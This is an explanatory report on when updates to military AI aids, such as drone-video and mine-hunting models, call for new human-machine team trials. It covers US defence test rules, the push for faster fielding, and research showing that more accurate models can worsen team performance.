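# When a software update to military AI requires a new trial of the human-machine team

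## Team trials, software releases and why their speeds differ

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help people with jobs such as watching drone video or reading sonar images. Usually the software suggests and a person decides. Before a military fields such an aid, it wants evidence that the person and the aid together do the job well enough, so it has trained people work with the aid and scores the results. Such a trial can take months to plan, run and analyse. The aid's model, the part that has learned from examples to recognise objects or signals, can change within days, so the aid's approval may rest on a trial of a model that is no longer in use.

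### An analyst, a drone and a box on a screen

In a simple example, an analyst watches live video from a drone while an AI aid draws boxes around shapes that might be military vehicles. The model scores how likely each shape is to be a military vehicle, and the aid shows a box only if the score is above a set level, called the alert threshold. The analyst accepts or rejects each box, and accepted ones go into a report. The analyst can also report vehicles that the aid missed. With a lower threshold, the aid catches more military vehicles but also marks more tractors and sheds.

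The US military began Project Maven in 2017. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days searching drone video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers guessed that models could sift the video and show analysts the objects of interest. Stanley called the guess "correct but insufficient" because the analysts were switching between eight disconnected screens. In his judgement, even the best vision models are useless in a workflow like that.

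A little algebra shows why. Suppose the model marks a share *m* of the real vehicles in the footage, the analyst accepts a share *a* of those correct marks, and the analyst finds a share *f* of the unmarked vehicles without help. The pair then reports this share of the vehicles:

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

With illustrative values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, the model finds 90% of the vehicles and the pair reports 84%. A full score would also count false reports and the time taken. Engineers can measure *m*, the share the model finds, overnight on stored footage without an analyst. The other two values depend on how tired the analyst is, how far she trusts the model's boxes and how many false ones she has already rejected that shift. Both can change when the model does. Acceptance, the decision that a stated version of a system is good enough to field, should therefore depend on the joint result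 and not on the model's accuracy.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a dogfighting program that comfortably beat a human pilot in simulation. Testers then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in the simulator led the pilots to shut the program down. These were safety pilots on early flights, not combat crews, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in service. But it shows that a program can win on its own in simulation and still fail when it flies with a pilot who can switch it off.

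### From a line to a loop

American military testing traditionally has two parts. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specification. For the drone aid, it would check whether the software runs on the analyst's workstation and whether the model finds enough of the vehicles in a labelled set of video. Operational testing is independent and checks whether the system helps typical users accomplish the mission in realistic conditions. A team trial is any test in which representative operators use the AI aid on realistic tasks and testers score the result that operator and aid produce together. An operational test of the drone aid would centre on a team trial, but a program can also run a team trial earlier.

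For aircraft, developmental testing came before operational testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a system that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went to the field. Testing and development were over once the system reached full operational capability, often years after it was first fielded. The report concludes that this process worked well for most weapon systems for about 70 years but fails for AI.

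It fails because work on a fielded model never reaches that end point. Suppose the drones move from desert to farmland. The model has seen few tractors and starts marking them as armoured vehicles. Field monitoring, which collects data on the model and its operators in real use to detect changes in performance, shows analysts rejecting far more marks than before. Engineers gather the new footage, have people label it, and retrain the model on the enlarged set. They then do regression testing, which means rerunning fixed tests, here on the old desert video, to check that what worked before still works. If the new version passes, it goes out to the analysts and monitoring starts again.

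Software developers use the term DevSecOps for the general practice of combining development, security checks and operation in one continuous, largely automated cycle of frequent releases. A model update can mean retraining the model, changing its alert threshold or replacing it with a different model. All three change what the analyst sees on the screen, even where the interface stays the same.

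Automation has already made part of the testing much faster. The National Academies found that one developer on Project Maven built tools that cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But the committee added that such tools still validate the accuracy of models "in isolation". In the notation above, they made *m* quick to measure, but measuring *a* and *f* has not sped up in the same way.

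### What a team trial takes

A trial of the drone aid is expensive partly because it needs professional analysts. Student volunteers would search video differently and trust the boxes differently. A unit that lends eight analysts for a fortnight has to do its regular work without them. The analysts also need training on the aid before anyone scores them, or the trial will measure their unfamiliarity with it.

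The testers also need footage that resembles a real mission, including its long empty stretches, and they have to know where every vehicle in it was. An analyst remembers a recording she has seen, so the testers cannot simply show her the same one with the aid and then without it.

The need to repeat sessions multiplies all of this work. Performance varies between people and from day to day, so a handful of sessions cannot separate the effect of the aid from the skill of the analysts who happened to take part. As an illustration, a modest design might have eight analysts work with and without the aid in three kinds of terrain, twice in each condition, for a total of 96 runs. At two hours each, the runs would take 192 hours of analyst time, which three workstations could just about fit into two working weeks. Each analyst would also need twelve different recordings of comparable difficulty,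 which someone would have to film or simulate first.

Last, people who did not build the aid have to analyse the results and write them up. Their independence makes the verdict more useful to whoever signs the acceptance, but the analysis takes longer because they start without the developer's knowledge of the system and have to agree with the program on what happened in each disputed run.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the same think tank event that the Air Force used to upgrade software such as its Distributed Common Ground System, an intelligence network, in "blocks" every couple of years. That left time for developmental tests, operational tests, a first fielding and a wider one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023), by two senior US test officials,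 describes the prevailing practice as a small number of "resource-intensive discrete events", with realistic mission scenarios coming late. It says that problems found that late are very hard to fix because programs seldom budget time or money for them.

Testing capacity is also limited. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, approved 65 individual test plans in fiscal 2024 and published 47 reports, according to its *Executive Summary*. Six AI aids, each updated monthly, would produce 72 new versions in a year. The comparison is rough because the armed services also run their own tests and many updates would never come near DOT&E, but a full operational test of every version is clearly not feasible.

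### Six months to six days: Project AMMO

The best-documented case of fast model updates is the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which retrains the target-recognition models on underwater drones that hunt for mines. The Navy started it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Like the drone aid, the project involves a human-machine team, in which the model picks out suspicious shapes and sailors review the images.

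These models need frequent retraining because the seabed varies so much. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major leading the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that an object on sand looks different from the same object on rock or among debris. His colleague Alex Campbell added that the adversary's tactics keep changing.

At a trade show in April 2024, Doug Beck, then DIU's director, described how much faster software updates to the Lionfish underwater drone had become, as Taylor (2024) reported in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*. Operators had to pull the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. New tools cut that to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with the Australians. Beck did not name AMMO in the remarks Taylor quoted, but his figures match the project's. Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue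 Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, reported DIU's own figure of a 97% cut in update time at an exercise in the fall of 2023, which would reduce six months to about five and a half days.

According to the Navy program manager's account in Edwards, the team at that exercise collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to the operators, all in under a week.

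The original update time is less certain than the six-day figure. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a post by the main contractor, Domino, reports that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. Perhaps the officials were counting only deployment. A six-day update in an exercise means that the Navy could issue a new model every six days, not that it does. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work, Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*. A Domino executive told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year.

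The project saved time by replacing postal delivery with remote delivery to drones on the surface, and by separating software updates from the hardware maintenance schedule. These changes speed up the movement of data and code, but not the process of finding out how well sailors work with a new model. Campbell told Bloomberg that the AI had halved the time needed to search the ocean floor, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and ran two days shorter. Commanders care about these results, but they describe sailors working with models from 2024 or earlier, and they become more out of date each time the model is retrained.

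AMMO may not be unusual for long. Shanahan expects updates to AI "in hours and days, not months and years", and the Pentagon now wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

### Six versions later

In another illustrative example, a team trial of the drone aid takes four months to plan, two weeks to run and two months to report, six and a half months in all, while the program releases a new model every month. If the testers choose the version to trial at the start of planning and keep to it, six newer ones will be out by the time the results arrive. The last-trialled version, meaning the most recent to have gone through a full team trial, will then be six releases behind the one the analyst is using.

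The result depends heavily on when the testers fix the version, as the table shows.

| Time between releases | Newer versions at the verdict, if testers fix the version when planning starts | Newer versions at the verdict, if testers fix it on the first day of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0 | 0 |
| Six months | 1 | 0 |
| One month | 6 | 2 |
| Six days | 32 | 12 |

The problem did not exist when software blocks came out every couple of years, though frequent releases had strained operational testing before AI did, for example on the F-35 fighter. With monthly releases, waiting until late in the process to choose the version for testing helps a good deal. But the analysts then train on one model and use another in the test, and the planners cannot build scenarios around the known weaknesses of a model that does not exist yet. Cutting the test from two weeks to one still leaves the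 count at six releases, because planning and reporting take up almost all of the time.

A program could also stop releasing updates until the trial results are in. Shanahan objects that a model left unchanged during a conflict becomes outdated while the adversary works on corrupting it, until it is "worse than not having AI in the first place". For six months, analysts using a frozen drone aid would have to keep rejecting the tractors it flags.

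The old trial still has some value. Six small retrainings may have left the analyst's work almost unchanged, or the second of them may have changed it a great deal, and testers can't tell which from the version number. The National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E on a middle course. Before the military fields a "substantive" update to an AI capability that performs a mission-critical or safety-critical job, especially one that can lead to lethal effects, testers should give it a "mini-OT", a small operational test, which they might run in simulation. The committee expected the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the change, and later versions usually to need less.

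That is sensible, but whoever signs off on the release still has to decide which changes are substantive. A new alert threshold changes only one number, yet it may affect the analyst's work more than a full retraining does. Before each monthly release, the person responsible for the drone aid needs to know whether the update requires new team testing. They also need to know what can replace a full trial when there isn't time to finish one, which is nearly always the case at this pace.

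## What defence rules require when a fielded model changes

No US rule lists the model updates that need a new team trial. Federal law requires an operational test before a major system goes into full production. After that, the duty to retest comes from Pentagon policy. The policy mostly lets the program manager, the official in charge of developing and maintaining a system, decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Since January 2026, the Pentagon's leaders have pressed for much faster fielding and ordered the creation of a board that can waive testing requirements set by policy but not those set by law.

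### What the law covers

Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law on the armed forces, establishes the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads DOT&E. Under section 4171, a major defence acquisition program, in practice an expensive weapon system, may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not meet this requirement.

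Section 4171 takes effect at a production decision, so it does not require a new test when the model is retrained in a system already in full production. Many AI aids never come under the section. The drone aid is software that can be copied to any number of workstations, and it probably costs far less than a major program.

Pentagon policy goes further. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually called Instruction 5000.98, also requires programs on the software acquisition pathway to complete initial operational testing to support fielding and full deployment. They cannot substitute a smaller "operational assessment". But this requirement, too, concerns the first version to reach the field and offers little guidance on later ones.

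Congress came closer to addressing model changes in section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. The section orders the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team, under its chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Until the framework exists, section 1533 gives program managers no rules to apply to a model update.

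### The policies still in force

DOT&E issued the three main policy documents on December 9, 2024: Instruction 5000.98, a manual on testing software and a manual on testing AI. At the end of August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), still showed the instruction with its original date and no changes. The department's list of manuals showed both manuals unchanged in June. In July, a new department instruction on cyber testing still cited Instruction 5000.98 and the software manual as the rules to follow. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records an April 2026 change to the general acquisition framework but none to Instruction 5000.98.

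Instruction 5000.98 refers testers of AI systems to "DoDM 5000.97", which may mislead readers. The AI manual was published as 5000.101, and in the official list 5000.97 is an instruction on digital engineering.

### The program manager writes the triggers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) fits the drone aid best because it focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the aid does from labelled video. The program manager must write a plan for the system's life after fielding, including "the criteria that will trigger" more operational testing and reports on performance. A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires the program to run a new team trial or a short team test. A short team test is a small test with operators that checks whether the result of an earlier full trial still holds after an update.

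The manual does not specify how far accuracy may move before a new trial is required, or list changes that always require one. A manager could write "a new trial after every retraining" or "a new trial if the mission changes", and either would meet the requirement for written criteria. DOT&E reviews the test documents for systems on its oversight list and can object to a weak criterion. There is a case for leaving the numbers out, since the manual covers both mine-hunting drones and maintenance software, and one threshold would suit few systems.

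The manual is more specific about test plans, which must state when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during the test itself, and what regression testing and validation follow. The plans must also identify which parts of the system's performance are changing and "how those changes relate to prior testing". That last requirement is the most useful when a model has changed since its trial, because testers must explain how the old trial relates to the new model instead of assuming a connection.

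The manual also covers minor technical changes. Testers must account for randomness in training, which can produce different models from the same data. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model, for example to move the drone aid from a workstation to a small computer on the aircraft.

Testers evaluate the operators as well as the system. Under the AI manual, they assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission. For the drone aid, these assessments relate to the analyst's two values, *a* and *f*, which testers cannot measure using stored video.

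The program also needs a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Independent testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, including the ability to roll back to an earlier version or switch to a safer mode if problems appear. Testers and the program manager should secure contract terms that give the government access to the developer's training data, trained models and training methods. Without these terms, the government may learn little about an update to the aid beyond its new version number.

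The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E plans to add both once test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the model that draws boxes on the analyst's screen, but not a language model that turns the boxes she accepts into a written report.

### Tests along the release pipeline

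The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), Manual 5000.96, has no exception for generative systems. It replaced 2010 guidelines that used a risk matrix to set the level of testing. The new manual sets tests for each phase of software work, and the table lists those that matter most for a model update.

| Phase | Tests and data most relevant to a model update | Decision they support |
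|---|---|---|
| Plan | Assessment of mission risk, test plans, definition of "done" | Start coding |
| Develop and build | Demonstrations of features, regression testing | Move to the test environment |
| Test and release | Regression testing, operational assessment, first usability tests | Move to pre-production |
| Deliver | Regression testing, user acceptance testing, another operational assessment, more usability tests | Move to production |
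| Deploy | Initial or follow-on operational test | Give the software to users |
| Operate | System monitoring, assessment of the software's value to users | Keep using it and plan new versions |

The leader of the development team decides when to release software to testing and production. The program manager decides when to deploy it to users, and so is mainly responsible for giving the analysts an updated model.

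Independent operational testing is necessary when data from the normal development cycle is "insufficient" to evaluate how the system performs in realistic conditions with trained users. For the drone aid, a thousand overnight runs on stored footage would probably be insufficient, because no analysts take part in them. If eight analysts had used the new model in a realistic exercise the week before, the data might be enough. The manual does not define "insufficient", so testers and program staff have to argue over whether the data is enough.

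Another passage, which sounds much stricter, requires the program's test strategy to include realistic mission scenarios to determine operational effectiveness "for each software release". This probably means that every release needs some operational evidence, though the amount can be small for a low-risk one, rather than that every monthly model needs an operational evaluation. The same manual lets the operational test agency, the armed service's independent test organisation, set the scope and type of testing, and it ties the objectives to risk, release schedule and available resources.

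The strategy must also cover users' workload, trust in the system and training, all "within the rapid software development cadence". Testers judge whether training and documentation keep up with each release. They must also validate the rollback procedure under realistic conditions after the developers have tried it.

### When old test data needs a second look

Only Instruction 5000.98 deals directly with test data that a later change may have made out of date. It requires testers to have a formal process for scoring data from earlier events if they want to count it towards an operational test. That process must include a review of "previously qualified data" that later hardware or software changes may have affected.

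Suppose eight analysts used version 3 of the drone aid in a March exercise, and the testers accepted the data as part of the evidence for an operational test. Version 5 arrives in May with a lower alert threshold. Someone must then decide whether the March results still count. The instruction gives no method for deciding this and does not require the testers to repeat the exercise.

The clause covers data that testers save during development for a later evaluation. A finished trial of a fielded system raises the same issue, and a program could sensibly apply the same review to every update, but the text does not require it.

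The instruction provides for follow-on operational testing of systems already in service. The grounds for it include a modification, an observed drop in performance, and a new operating environment, mission or threat. So the drone aid may need new testing when the drones move from desert to farmland, even if the model hasn't changed. AI-enabled systems are supposed to get "more dynamic" follow-on testing, but the instruction sets no interval or sample size for it.

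Follow-on testing applies to most acquisition routes, but the instruction makes exceptions for urgent purchases and the "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding. If a manager chose one of these routes for speed, the usual rule for later changes may not apply.

The instruction makes trials with operators easier to arrange by directing testers to make the most of training events and military exercises, where crews are already present. It also limits the contractor's employees to the work they would do in real operations, so the developer's engineers cannot take the analysts' place.

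### Weapons that select targets

Stricter rules apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense sets out these rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, so a program should check the official list for a newer version before relying on the January 2023 text described here.

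The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a drone aid that only helps an analyst write reports. If the same aid pointed out targets to the operator of an armed drone, the directive would probably cover it, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators".

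The directive's scope may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring many more decision aids under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update of the definitions.

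After initial operational testing, any change to a covered weapon must go through appropriate testing, as DOT&E directs, to check that critical safety features still work. Testers use automated tools where feasible and look for new "operating states". A loitering munition, for example, might have states for searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. A change to the permitted moves between these states, such as allowing the munition to go from tracking to attacking without approval, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

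Retraining the target-recognition component usually leaves the munition's states and the permitted transitions between them unchanged, but it can change which vehicles cause the munition to switch from searching to tracking. Read literally, the directive's clause on whole-system tests would not cover that update, and the program would have to rely on the general duty to test any further change.

Some changes also require new approval from senior officials. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review it again, before formal development and before fielding. No one has set a numerical threshold for how much they must differ. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for an urgent military need, but the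 waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

### Orders to move faster

By contrast, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, orders the chief digital and AI officer to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It makes the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models. The stated reason is that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

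The 30-day rule requires a delivery schedule that makes fast deployment possible. It does not require every unit to switch to every new model by day 30. A program manager who receives a model on day 20 can still hold it back from the analysts, but will have to explain the delay to leaders who measure deployment speed and receive monthly reports on the strategy's main projects.

The same strategy lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and security authorisations. The under secretary for research and engineering is to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which will meet monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The board could therefore waive nearly all the requirements for retesting after an update, including the duty to write triggers. It cannot waive Section 4171, which is statute, but that section seldom applies to updates.

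The board also changes who can grant an exception. Under the AI manual, DOT&E approves departures from the procedures for systems on its oversight list. The board answers to an official whose main job is research and development. The strategy does not cancel the manuals, so unless the board grants a waiver, a program manager must still provide the triggers, the regression plan and the monitoring plan.

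The 30-day rule is most clearly aimed at commercial generative models, such as those behind GenAI.mil, the Department of War's internal AI service. The department also wants AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The AI manual does not apply to any of these agents that run on generative models. The fastest updates are therefore subject to the fewest rules, which is probably the most serious weakness in the arrangement.

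### Is delay worse than imperfection?

The strategy justifies moving quickly on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for replacing long testing before release with a cycle in which operators try AI tools in the field, send feedback within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

The argument has some force. Suppose the old drone model marks 80% of vehicles and the new one marks 90%. With either model, the analyst accepts 90% of correct marks and finds 30% of the vehicles the model misses. The share of vehicles that the analyst and model report together then rises from 78% to 84%. If 1,000 vehicles pass under the drones during a six-month trial, keeping the old model until the trial ends means 60 fewer vehicles are reported.

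But the calculation assumes that the analyst treats the new model's marks as she treated the old ones. If she accepts only 80% of the new model's correct marks, the pair reports 75% of the vehicles, and the quick release results in 30 fewer reported vehicles. In this example, the new model is worth releasing only if her acceptance rate stays above about 83%. Neither the vendor nor the program can know her acceptance rate until analysts have used the model. A quick test with operators would help to estimate it, so the program doesn't have to choose between speed and testing.

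Congress's audit office, GAO, also wants testing to support faster delivery, but by different means. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (Oakley, 2026), it recommended that the Pentagon rewrite its policies to involve testers in acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and collect users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO's approach answers the strategy better than defending six-month trials would, because GAO accepts that slow testing has drawbacks.

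Other critics have focused on rights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, continues the push for speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from governance first to adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That objection matters, but it does not address how much testing an updated model needs.

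### What NSPM-11 adds

The memorandum still requires national security agencies to use "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, to assure their AI systems. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

This second provision matters for updates because a vendor could otherwise change the model behind an online service overnight, before the program could apply its triggers. A contract that requires notice and consent gives the program time to decide whether a new trial is needed. NSPM-11 does not define a material modification, so the contract should, and its definition should cover a new alert threshold.

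The White House also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. Two White House officials then review the methods before any publication, and some may stay classified. The memorandum defines the desired qualities as reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. All four are properties of the system rather than measures of how well an operator performs with it, so a model could meet all four standards and still need a team trial.

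More rules are on the way. Agencies must review their AI policies every year to keep them consistent with the memorandum. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since September 8. If AI helps developers write code faster, testers may well have more releases to test. A Senate committee has also backed rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacts such rules, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them.

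### Fewer people to check

DOT&E has much less capacity to check compliance with these rules than when it wrote the manuals. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office (Everstine, *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*). The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cut is expected to save more than $300 million a year, and the office will keep its statutory duties, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025).

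Checking a program's retesting triggers for a fielded model is largely a matter of policy rather than law, so it is the kind of work most likely to be dropped when an office cuts back to its legal minimum. Several retesting clauses in Directive 3000.09 apply only "as directed by" DOT&E, and they have little effect if nobody there has time to give the direction.

The cuts leave in place the armed services' own test agencies, which run most of the tests. But the software manual calls for those agencies to work inside the development cycle only "as resources allow". A program with a fast release schedule may have to pay for testers' time to include them in that cycle.

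### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers a system's whole life, so assurance continues after the system enters service. Defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee their AI work, and the riskiest projects need approval from more senior officials or ministers.

Britain's JSP 936 does not set a threshold for a new team trial either. Its main advantage is that a named senior officer outside the project team answers for how the organisation uses AI. In the American system, the program manager writes the triggers for a new trial but is also under pressure to release on time. An American program could adopt the British idea without a new rule by having someone outside the program sign the triggers.

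### What the program has to decide

For the drone aid, the US rules leave these decisions to the program manager, in some cases together with the operational test agency:

- which retrainings, threshold changes and model replacements require a new team trial, which require a short team test, and which require neither
- which regression tests to run, on what footage, and how large a loss on old cases to accept
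- whether the data from development is sufficient without an independent test
- whether results from the last-trialled version still apply to the new one
- how many analysts a follow-on test needs, and how often to hold one
- what change in field data should lead to a retest or a rollback
- what counts as a material change that the vendor must report and the government must approve
- whether to ask the Barrier Removal Board for a waiver, and what evidence to offer in place of the test

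For a generative model the list is longer, because the program must also choose the test methods that the AI manual would otherwise prescribe. The manual requires the plan for the system's life after fielding to include the triggers, so the manager should settle them before the first update arrives, while no release is awaiting approval.

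## How a more accurate model can make the team perform worse

A team can perform worse after an update that makes its model more accurate, because part of an analyst's skill is knowing where the old model goes wrong. Such an update can therefore require a new team trial, although a fall in the model's accuracy is the most obvious trigger.

Suppose the drone aid often marks farm trailers as missile launchers but is nearly always right about tanks on open ground. After a few weeks, the analyst examines every box around a trailer and accepts the boxes on open ground at a glance. Engineers then retrain the model. The new version makes fewer errors overall and handles trailers well, but it marks some burnt-out wrecks on open ground as working tanks. Her screen doesn't show that the pattern of errors has changed, so she keeps examining trailers when she no longer needs to and can miss the mislabelled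 wrecks.

### Counting the new errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users have learned from experience. They borrowed the term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their score for a model update is a simple fraction:

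backward compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

The score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors and 0 if it fails on every case the old model got right. Engineers can calculate it overnight from stored footage, though a small test set may contain few of the cases that changed.

The score cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, because the gain in accuracy is the share of cases that the update fixes minus the share that it breaks. A gain of three points could come from fixing 3% of cases and breaking none, or from fixing 10% and breaking 7%.

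Bansal and colleagues also defined a local version, in which an update is compatible for a given user if the new model is right wherever that user trusted the old one and the old one was right. A new error on a trailer therefore doesn't make the update incompatible for an analyst who examines every trailer anyway. But a program with dozens of analysts can hardly track what each of them trusts, so it has to rely on the overall score, which counts a new error on a trailer the same as one on open ground.

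### The experiment with Marvin

The workshop paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a test of the idea in an online game. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true labels were random, so workers could not become good at sorting by themselves, but they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all blue squares.

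For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. One who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object on average.

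Each worker sorted 150 objects. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the pattern without adding errors, for example from all blue squares to only small ones. A third group received an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects that it used to get right.

The compatible update improved the team's score, but the incompatible one lowered it below that of teams with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Scores then settled again as workers learned the new pattern.

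Under the pay scheme, the loss from an update can be much larger than the gain. A worker who knows all of Marvin's errors earns just 0.2 cents more per object with the better Marvin, and only after she has learned its new pattern of errors. If all the new errors fell on objects on which she used to trust Marvin, and she kept her old habits, her earnings would drop from 3.2 cents to 0.2 cents per object.

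The experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular size of effect. A wrong acceptance cost workers four times what a right one earned them, and a different ratio would change the size of the effect. Workers also saw the result after every object, so they probably relearned much faster than an analyst who seldom finds out what a marked object really was.

### Penalising new errors in training

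Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. For each of three tasks, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The second model was better every time, but backward compatibility was only 40% to 76%. In the worst case, the new model got 60% of the cases wrong that the old model had got right. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a much bigger change than a typical monthly retraining, so these scores are probably lower than routine updates would produce.

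Their remedy is to change what the model optimises. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its loss, *L*, which is a measure of how wrong the model is on the training examples. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

*L*c = *L* + λ × *D*

Here *D* equals the loss on examples that the old model got right and zero on the others. The engineers choose λ (lambda), which sets how much new errors matter. An example that the old model got right counts 1 + λ times as much as one that it got wrong, so setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

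At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Beyond some point, each further gain in compatibility came with a larger loss of accuracy. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but the new model then learns the old one's mistakes too.

Other researchers have since developed more methods, which *FlipGuard* (2024) traces from image recognition to language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reduced new errors in language models while mostly keeping the performance gains. It also found more new errors in updates that brought smaller gains, which is a reason to check a monthly retraining for new errors even when its accuracy has hardly changed. The problem persists in better models, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) still studies answers that go from right to wrong when a newer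 language model replaces an older one.

### A thousand cases

Suppose the drone aid judges 1,000 shapes. The old model is right on 900 of them and the new one on 930, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. Both are right on 880, so backward compatibility is 880 ÷ 900, or 97.8%. Despite that high figure, the new model gets 20 shapes wrong that the old one got right.

The analyst accepts the old model's answer in the 900 cases where she knows it is reliable. She judges the other 100 herself and gets 80% of them right.

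| Cases | Number | Team correct before the update | Just after | Once she has learned the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 880 | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Only the old model right | 20 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Only the new model right | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Neither right | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 960 | 986 |

The team scores 98.0% before the update, 96.0% just after it and 98.6% once the analyst has fully learned where the new model errs. The 20 new errors account for the whole initial drop. The 50 cases that the new model has fixed bring no benefit at first because the analyst still judges them herself.

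Three new models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects:

| New errors | Backward compatibility | Model accuracy | Team just after | Team once she has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 93% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| 70 | 92.2% | 93% | 91.0% | 98.6% |

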